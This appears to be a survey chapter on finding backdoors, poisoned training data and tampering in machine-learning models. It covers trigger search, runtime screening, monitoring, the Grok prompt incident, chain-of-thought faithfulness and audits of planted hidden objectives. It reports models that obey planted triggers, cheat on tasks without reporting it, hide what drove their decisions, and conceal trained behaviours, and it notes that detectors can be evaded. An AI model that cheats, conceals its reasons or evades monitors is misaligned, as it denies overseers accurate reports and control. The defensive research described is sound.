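Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple search. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time.

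Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works, but their test was easier than a search in practice would be. They had put the planted trigger on the list, and they inserted every token at the position where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger. Even for single tokens, the look-up needs about 3.6 million responses per model. If the trigger were two tokens from the same list, there would be 576 million ordered pairs to search.

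The trigger could also be hard to identify because other tokens had the same effect. In one safety classifier, 22 other tokens caused the unwanted behaviour more often than the trigger did. In another, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the ranking did little to distinguish it.

Hughes and colleagues found that the weights can help separate triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to the input alter the way a behaviour, such as refusing, depends on the weights. Planted triggers sharply reduced this sensitivity, apparently because they make the computation bypass the usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only the effective tokens that reduced it by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the planted triggers. The filter still needs a list of candidates that includes the trigger.

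Some backdoors also respond to inputs other than their original trigger, which could make them easier to notice. One model poisoned with trigger phrases that refer to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. Poisoning also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10%. An examiner can see this shift only by comparing the model with a clean version trained in the same way.

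### Making clean reference models

Examiners who lack a clean reference model may be able to make one. In TrojAI, one of the most successful methods for judging a single model was to train several "student" models to imitate it. If the original had a backdoor, the students differed from it in ways that a statistical test could detect.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which a consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that sells machine learning as a service. The authority supplies its own training data and specifies how the company should train the model. The company may secretly add a semantic backdoor, which responds to a kind of natural image instead of an added pattern, so there is no small patch for trigger inversion to find. For example, the company could train a model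 that recognises vehicles and animals to classify pictures of flowers as trucks.

The authority can train its own models for comparison because it knows the clean data and the training method. Berta and colleagues used 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. They measured how differently two models respond to the same images, and scored the company's model by its median distance from the clean models. They then chose the threshold that best separated their own clean and poisoned models. The company's backdoor could involve images the authority had never considered.

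They reported the results as Youden's J:

J = share of poisoned models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method scored 0.86, with two mistakes among the 28 models. It scored 1.00 when the authority also asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to make it fail. This probably helps because it makes the clean models more alike. K-Arm, an established form of trigger inversion, scored between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models.

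Building a reference pool is realistic for a regulator testing image models of moderate size. A bank that has bought a finished credit model usually lacks the supplier's data and training method, which it would need to build one. The test covers only the model that the company trained for the mystery shopper, and a dishonest company could treat its real customers differently.

### Tracing poison in the training data

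An examiner who holds the training data can look for the planted examples themselves. If there is also a triggered input, influence functions can trace the model's output back to the examples behind it. Koh and Liang introduced this statistical technique to modern machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z on a case being explained is

influence = −∇L(case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's loss on an example, and ∇L is the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. The formula estimates how the loss on the case would change if training gave slightly more weight to z. When the examiner calculates this estimate for the output the model actually gave, the training examples that contributed most to that output have the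 most negative values.

For example, suppose a lender predicts the same default risk for everyone, based on the average among 100 past borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted. The method estimates that removing one defaulter would lower the prediction by 0.0080. Recalculating the average without that borrower lowers it by 0.0081.

For a large neural network, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it, which makes the estimates less reliable. Poisoned examples can also be redundant. If 250 documents teach the same backdoor, removing one leaves 249, so each may seem to matter little. The examiner also needs a triggered case to start from, as in Adebayo and colleagues' tests with tagged images.

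Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, don't require an input known to contain the trigger. Both start by running every training example of one class through the model and recording the activity in a late layer. They rely on poisoned examples producing different activity from the others in their class, because the model classifies them by the trigger.

The spectral method subtracts the class's average activity from each example and finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. Example i then gets the score

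sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

where aᵢ is its activity and ā is the class average. If a few poisoned examples are responsible for most of the variation, they get the highest scores. Activation clustering compresses the activity to a few numbers per example, commonly ten, and splits the class into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, the examiner treats it as suspect.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods. Tamang added a small white square to between 1% and 10% of the training images and gave them a false label. On small chest X-rays, activation clustering caught more than 99% of the poisoned images. A score that combined the two methods ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one at least 99.6% of the time.

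On CIFAR-10, both methods failed when 10% of the images were poisoned, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of attempts. Clustering caught none of the poisoned images, and the spectral method ranked them correctly only 54.5% of the time. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so moving 10% of all images into one class doubled its size and made half of it poisoned. Tamang's version of clustering flags a group only if it contains at most 35% of its class, so it could not flag the poisoned half.

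Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the formula suggests a reason. When half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned examples. Both groups are then equally far from the average, and squaring the distance removes the sign that would tell them apart. An examiner could probably still have noticed that one class had twice as many images as the others.

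Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. In two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. The runs differed only in their random starting point.

An attacker may need far less poison than in these tests. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could install a backdoor in language models of every size they trained. If each document had 1,000 tokens, they would make up about a millionth of the largest training set. The lowest rate Tamang tested, 1%, is about 10,000 times higher. Both methods also examine one class at a time, and language model training data are not neatly divided into classes. Searching the data is therefore most promising for smaller, labelled datasets, such as a hospital's images or a bank's loan records.

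### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a company screens 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned. Its detector catches 90% of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned models | Clean models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
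| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. If half the models were poisoned, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. HTell's benchmark was even more favourable, because poisoned models outnumbered clean ones by more than eight to one. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, about 4.5% of HTell's alarms would be correct, based on its published error rates.

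Nobody knows how common poisoned models are, and the answer surely depends on their source. If one in ten models from an anonymous uploader were poisoned, two-thirds of those flagged by the detector in the table would be poisoned. A company can also test flagged models again with a different detector. If about one in 1,000 models were poisoned, and the second detector had the same error rates and independent errors, about 24% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. The real figure would probably be lower, because a natural weakness in a clean model may trigger both detectors.

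About one in 9,500 of the models that pass screening is poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. This holds only if the detector catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers actually use, and published tests are a poor guide to whether it does.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. Researchers mostly used simple, visible triggers with false labels, and almost never tested defences against attackers who knew about them and tried to evade them. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones.

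An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. The examiner can try the recovered trigger on new inputs, compare the model with an earlier version or another supplier's model, and ask to see the training data. For a credit model with a few dozen inputs, the examiner could also test unusual values of each input. That would probably reveal the 7,313-euro trigger, though it could miss a trigger that requires a particular combination of inputs.

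### Removing a backdoor

Operators often want to repair a poisoned model, because training a new one can be expensive. TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity, which is the share of the trigger's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of normal accuracy it keeps. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

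One method, selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then restores the normal skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Other methods remove suspicious units from the network or correct its internal activity while it runs. In a test on image classifiers, correcting internal activity reduced the trigger's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Removing weights left the trigger working 24% of the time and cut accuracy to 71% on poisoned models and 51% on clean ones.

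Repairs to language models were much less successful. On the programme's leaderboard in late 2024, the best entry still left triggers working about 66% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely, even after finding it. A repair that stops the recovered trigger from working may not stop a variant of it, or a second trigger that the examiner never found. An operator with training data it trusts is safer training a new model.

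## Can manipulated inputs or a changed model be noticed while the system runs?

Finding a backdoor in a finished model is hard partly because the examiner has no input that contains the trigger. Once the model is running, an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to submit such an input, and the operator can screen each input as it arrives. The operator can also record explanations over months and look for gradual or sudden shifts in them. The operator needs separate checks to find out whether the model is still the one examiners approved.

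### A swapped label in hospital records

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used SHAP to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. The data covered 147,000 procedures, with 2,185 inputs for each. They trained the model on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical software fault.

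The swap was not visible in the model's average error, so Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the inputs. An input's value is negative if it reduced the error and positive if it increased it. In the plot for room 6, the values changed sharply at the moment of the swap.

As a simplified example, suppose procedures in room 6 take 40 minutes longer than those elsewhere, and the model has learned to add 40 minutes for them. Without the room label, its predictions for room 6 would be 40 minutes too short on average, so the label lowers the squared error by 40², or 1,600. After the swap, the procedures labelled "room 6" take place in room 13 and need no extra time. The model still adds 40 minutes, so the label now raises the squared error by 1,600.

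If each room handles 2% of procedures, the swap adds 4% of 1,600, or 64, to the average squared error. If that average was 3,000, the increase is about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Attributing the predictions to their inputs would not have revealed the swap either, because the label adds 40 minutes both before and after it.

Attributing errors requires knowing the true outcomes. A hospital has them the same day, but a lender may have to wait years. Calculating the average error for each room would probably have exposed the swap too, though someone would have had to think of grouping the errors by room. Monitoring every input avoids the need to think of the right grouping, but if each of 2,185 inputs raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, the hospital would get about 22 false alarms per check.

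The same plots also revealed two real problems that nobody had known about. A temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records had increased the error attributed to the input for general anaesthesia. An input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually went from improving predictions to worsening them because new technology and staffing had changed how long a treatment for the condition took.

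The three alarms had different causes: deliberate tampering, a software fault and a change in medical practice. Each alarm showed that an input's relationship to the model's errors had changed, but someone had to investigate the hospital's records and procedures to learn who or what had changed it.

### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

Operators who don't know the actual outcomes can still monitor how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) measure these contributions with SHAP values for a set of older cases and a set of new ones, then train a simple classifier to tell from a case's SHAP values which set it belongs to. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its inputs much as before. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients show which inputs account for the difference.

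Monitoring SHAP values can reveal changes that ordinary checks on the inputs miss. In one simulation, the model's output depended on the product of two inputs. Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between these inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing the range or spread of either. Statistical tests on each input separately found no significant difference, but the same tests on the SHAP values found a highly significant one. The method also avoids false alarms from changes in inputs that the model doesn't use.

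Explanations can shift without affecting decisions. Suppose a lender's model adds points for debt to points for missed payments. If applicants' debts fall while their missed payments rise to match, the SHAP values of both inputs will shift, but the spread of risk scores can stay the same. However, two individual cases with different predictions must have different SHAP values. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves this from the fact that a case's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus a fixed average.

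The method also misses some changes, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. SHAP values depend on the model, the applicant's details and the comparison group. If interest rates rise and borrowers with the same details start to default more often, these three stay the same, so the attributions will look normal while the lender's losses grow.

Even when the inputs do change, a common way of summarising attributions can hide the harm. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained models on several datasets, added noise to the test data and compared the most important inputs before and after. On the COMPAS data, they disturbed the inputs for age and race:

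| Group | Wrongly classed as likely to reoffend, before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Age was not among the five inputs with the highest SHAP values before or after the change, so an examiner who checked only those five could have missed the change. On artificial data, one model's ranking accuracy fell from 94.7% to 84.6% while its top five inputs stayed in the same order. In other tests the attributions did change. When noise reduced a model's ranking accuracy on community crime data from 90.2% to 81.1%, only one of its top three inputs stayed in the top three.

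Most of these changes were artificial, but one came from the COVID-19 pandemic. Zafar and colleagues trained two models on US consumer spending from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020. Both became slightly less accurate. One model's top five inputs did not change, while the other's changed order and one input dropped out of the top five.

A list of top inputs is a crude summary, and Mougan and colleagues' classifier might have detected some of the changes that the list missed. Zafar and colleagues instead combine SHAP with other warning signs, including a direct test for changes in the inputs and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. Their system raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including one where ranking accuracy had fallen by only 0.01 percentage points. Every test involved some change in the data, so the tests did not measure how often the system would raise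 an alarm when nothing had changed.

Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool of any kind. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The hospital study replayed old records instead of monitoring a live system. Attributions may be more useful for diagnosing a change than for detecting it, and *DriftGuard* (2026) uses them for diagnosis in supply-chain forecasting.

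### Screening individual inputs

A single triggered input would barely affect monthly averages, so operators need a different method to catch it. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed for image classifiers, relies on the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in the picture:

1. Make several copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the model on every blended copy.
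3. Measure how uncertain the model is about the copies.
4. Flag the original image if the uncertainty is unusually low.

A handwritten 8 blended with a 5 is ambiguous, so the model should be unsure what it is. If the 8 carries a trigger that makes the model answer "7", the trigger usually survives the blending and the model confidently answers "7" every time. Gao and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average entropy of the predictions:

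H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

N is the number of copies, and yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for copy n. With ten classes, H is about 3.3 if the model gives every class the same probability for every copy, and close to 0 if it gives nearly all the probability to one class each time. The operator can set the threshold using only clean images and needs only query access to the model.

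Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of images and triggers, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images in one test and none in the other four. It also detected a trigger that covered the whole image, a kind that Neural Cleanse can miss. For road signs, ten copies were enough, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to the 5 the model needed for its prediction.

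If a model processes a million clean images a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means STRIP will flag about 10,000 of them, which is a burden. But a correct alarm is valuable because it gives an examiner the triggered input they need before attribution can help identify the trigger.

STRIP works less well when its assumptions fail:

- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** An attacker can train a trigger to work on pictures of cats but not of ships, for example. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples.
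- **Models that are rarely confident.** *Like Oil and Water* (2025) applied STRIP to models trained to perform well for every group in the data. No threshold caught the triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones, probably because this training makes models less certain about all inputs.
- **Decisions with only two outcomes.** A lender could replace some of an applicant's details at random and see whether the model still approves the loan. But an applicant with an excellent record might be approved almost every time without any trigger.

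Other screening methods are also unreliable outside the conditions they were designed for. *STEP* (2026) tested backdoors in a speech model. STRIP detected two simple added sounds almost perfectly, but two other methods did no better than chance on any of the seven attacks, and a third sometimes ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Abad and colleagues tested Scale-Up, another method that looks for unusually stable predictions, on photographs from 100 classes. With Scale-Up in place, triggers still worked 48.6% of the time when attackers had poisoned 0.5% of the training images, and 84.3% when they had poisoned 20%.

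Screening can also reduce accuracy. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector that learned from 288 clean and poisoned models to reject triggered images. It cut the triggers' success rate to 20%, but accuracy on clean images was only 84% for poisoned models and 91% for clean ones.

An attacker can fool a model that has no backdoor by slightly altering an ordinary input. Attributions for these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, can look unusual because the model is responding to features that normally matter little. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, found that attribution scores were spread differently for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, and used the spread to detect the adversarial images.

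Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, applied a related approach to face recognition. They identified the parts of a network that respond to features such as eyes and noses, then built a second version that relied more heavily on those parts. The system flagged an image when the two versions identified the face differently. It detected 94% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary ones. But the following year, Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker who took the detector into account could evade it.

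This is a general weakness of such detectors. An attacker who knows which pattern the operator looks for can search for an input that fools the model without producing that pattern. By Abad and colleagues' own count, about 58% of the backdoor defences they reviewed consider such an attacker, so tests against one are less rare than they suggest. Unless otherwise stated, published detection rates are therefore best read as results against attackers who aren't trying to avoid the detector.

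### Checking that the approved model is still running

Attributions cannot prove that someone has altered a model. They may shift because the applicants have changed, or stay the same after someone has installed a backdoor. An operator can get much stronger evidence from a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight in a model file changes the file's hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

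The operator records the hash when examiners approve the model, and recalculates it whenever the system loads the file. A mismatch proves that the file has changed, but not how, why or by whom. A version record can supply those details if it logs every change and who approved it. The operator should keep the original hash and the version record where people who can edit the model cannot alter them.

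Someone who cannot read the file can submit a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals. A credit model should give the same stored application the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If a change affects 1% of applications, a random set of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected application. The set would probably not include a rare trigger such as the request for exactly 7,313 euros.

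These checks and attribution monitoring detect different events:

| Event | Hash of the model file | Attributions | Fixed test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a backdoor | Changes | May look normal until someone uses the trigger | Change only if a case contains the trigger |
| Software swaps two room labels | Stays the same | Error attributions change | Stay the same if sent straight to the model |
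| Similar borrowers start to default more often | Stays the same | Error attributions can change once outcomes are known | Stay the same |
| The operator installs a routine update | Changes | May change | May change |

The operator also has to protect everything outside the model file that affects decisions, such as the lender's risk limit and the software that prepares the inputs. For a chatbot, this includes the system prompt, the written instructions that the operator supplies along with the user's messages.

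On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Users noticed and shared the replies, and news organisations reported on them. The next day, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May had bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

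If xAI's account is complete, checking a hash of Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong, because only the prompt had changed. Automatically comparing the live prompt with the last approved version would have revealed the change at once. Fixed test questions might also have revealed it, since the topic came up in unrelated replies.

An examiner with access to the prompt might have used attribution to trace the odd replies to the new instruction. But attribution could not have shown that the instruction was unauthorised, because that depends on who had permission to change the prompt. Users could tell from the replies alone that Grok was behaving strangely, but they had to rely on xAI's statement for the cause.

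## What can be established about a language model in use?

xAI could trace Grok's odd replies to a change in a short prompt, but the cause of a language model's output is usually harder to isolate. A credit model turns a few dozen or a few hundred inputs into one number, whereas a language model may read a whole contract and write several pages in response. It can also write an explanation of its own output, which no credit model can do.

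### Long inputs and open-ended outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt x and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

SHAP divides a single number among the inputs. If the model answers a hiring question with "yes" or "no", that number can be the probability of "yes". If it writes a rejection letter, P(y | x) is the probability of the letter's exact wording, so an attribution would explain the choice of "regret" over "sorry" as well as the rejection.

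A CV of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of tokens, so SHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Deleting tokens at random also produces broken sentences, and the model's response to those is a poor guide to its response to normal text. Many systems pick each output token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. An examiner then has to repeat each query to distinguish a real effect from chance.

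Changing one meaningful part of the input works better. An examiner can replace the name on a CV, leave the rest unchanged and compare how often the model recommends an interview. This needs only query access, but the examiner must first suspect that the name matters. If the model's own explanation were reliable, it might reveal a cause nobody suspected.

### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other, so it may leave out the real cause of the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

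Researchers test this by planting a cause themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, and ask again with an added first line stating that a Stanford professor thinks this option is correct.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option.
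4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models justified answers without acknowledging what had influenced them, such as worked examples in which the first option was always correct. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a 2025 study of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that these models also usually failed to mention the hints they had relied on, with acknowledgement rates below 20%.

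Reasoning models still seem to explain themselves more faithfully than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though it used only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions is weak evidence of faithfulness in hiring. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automatic measures of unfaithful reasoning fail where models are wrong, which is where an examiner most needs them.

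The hint test checks whether a model's reasoning includes a known cause of its answer. Examiners can also edit a step in the reasoning to see whether that step affects the answer. Suppose a model assessing a loan writes that the applicant's debt payments take up 30% of their income, and then approves the loan. An examiner can change the figure to 60% and let the model continue from there. If it still approves the loan, the decision probably didn't depend on that step.

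*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write down different arguments, and those arguments might then produce the answer. In that case the reasoning is incomplete but not false. Reasoning may also mention a hint that had no influence. The objection is fair about faithfulness, but an incomplete account can still hide what matters to the person affected. For example, a rejected candidate could receive a list of real weaknesses that omits the decisive factor, their race.

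Models also leave out causes that nobody planted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, which it defined as completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model tested for this attempted to cheat. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought and did not reliably report it when asked.

### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning would reveal discrimination in hiring. They took 111 real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or white, and male or female. The model decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview, answering only "yes" or "no" in some cases and reasoning briefly first in others. Every prompt included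 one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over all four.

The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts, where four models with published weights had racial gaps in interview rates of at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts. With details from Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points.

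The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They persisted when the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description.

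Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the signal of race or gender reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and Claude did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

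An employer who read these explanations would have seen only ordinary reasons for hiring or rejecting someone. The evidence of discrimination came from comparing decisions on otherwise identical CVs, as in the tests of credit models that change only the group entry. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful when a model has to work through a problem to solve it. Screening CVs is different, because almost any CV offers a plausible reason for either decision.

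Removing names did not solve the problem. In another test, the CVs were anonymous but listed membership of a university's alumni network. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which have historically Black student bodies, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models with published weights favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, so the university was a proxy for race.

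### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal activity. They ran made-up scenarios through each model, some about Black people and others about white people, and averaged the activity in each layer for each group. After some rescaling, the difference between the two averages gives a direction u for race, much like the concept vectors in TCAV. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces the activity v at every token with

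v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activity lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose the activity averages 4 along this direction for one group and 2 for the other. The edit then sets it to 3 for every candidate and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5 points for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The edit also narrowed the gaps caused by universities, even though Karvonen and Marks found the directions without using information about universities. This suggests the models were responding to race and not just to a university's prestige.

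The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts did not include detailed job descriptions. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's service can repeat the test with changed names but cannot edit the model.

### Reading internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than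 GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An examiner with weight access can look at the model's internal activity instead. The simplest tool is a probe, the kind of classifier that TrojAI researchers trained to recognise triggered prompts. It computes

score = w · a + c

where a is the activity at one token. Training on labelled examples sets w and c so that a high score indicates whatever the examiner is looking for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Probes are fast enough to check a model while it runs, but the examiner needs examples of the behaviour to train them.

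A probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's decision. For example, a probe could probably detect gender from a hiring model's activity even if the model ignored gender completely, because the model has read the candidate's first name. To test whether the information affects the decision, the examiner has to change that information, as Karvonen and Marks did.

Sparse features don't require the examiner to choose a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates any activity as a sum of a few of them:

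a ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Nearly all the numbers f are zero for any one token. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, for example as "criticism of government". The labels can be wrong, and the list of features may not include the concept that matters.

### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate internal activity directly into sentences. They make two copies of the model. The first receives the activity h from one token and writes a description z of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error

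‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. This formula does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of text. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

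The tool helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

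However, the descriptions contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were true more often than specific ones, and that statements repeated across several tokens were more reliable. They could check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but claims about what the model was computing can't be checked this way.

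For those claims, the researchers used indirect tests. They checked whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity referred to being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned it. The descriptions also referred to testing in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions were accurate. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

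### Audits for planted behaviours

Researchers can plant hidden behaviours in a model to measure how well examiners find them. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

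According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, access to the training data was crucial to success in the earlier audits of this model. AI agents that later replaced the human teams could succeed using sparse features, but only if the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, including the fictional documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their own agents a tool, trained only on general text, that translates the model's activity into text. These agents could find the root cause without the training data, while sparse features trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the tool's description of the model's activity referred to known biases of reward models.

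The tool had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model and so already contained traces of the fictional documents. It also worked only at some layers, and at a later one it identified individual biases but not what connected them. More access did not always help. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data did better than agents that could search all of it, because the revealing documents were in the first stage and the agents with full access mostly searched the later ones.

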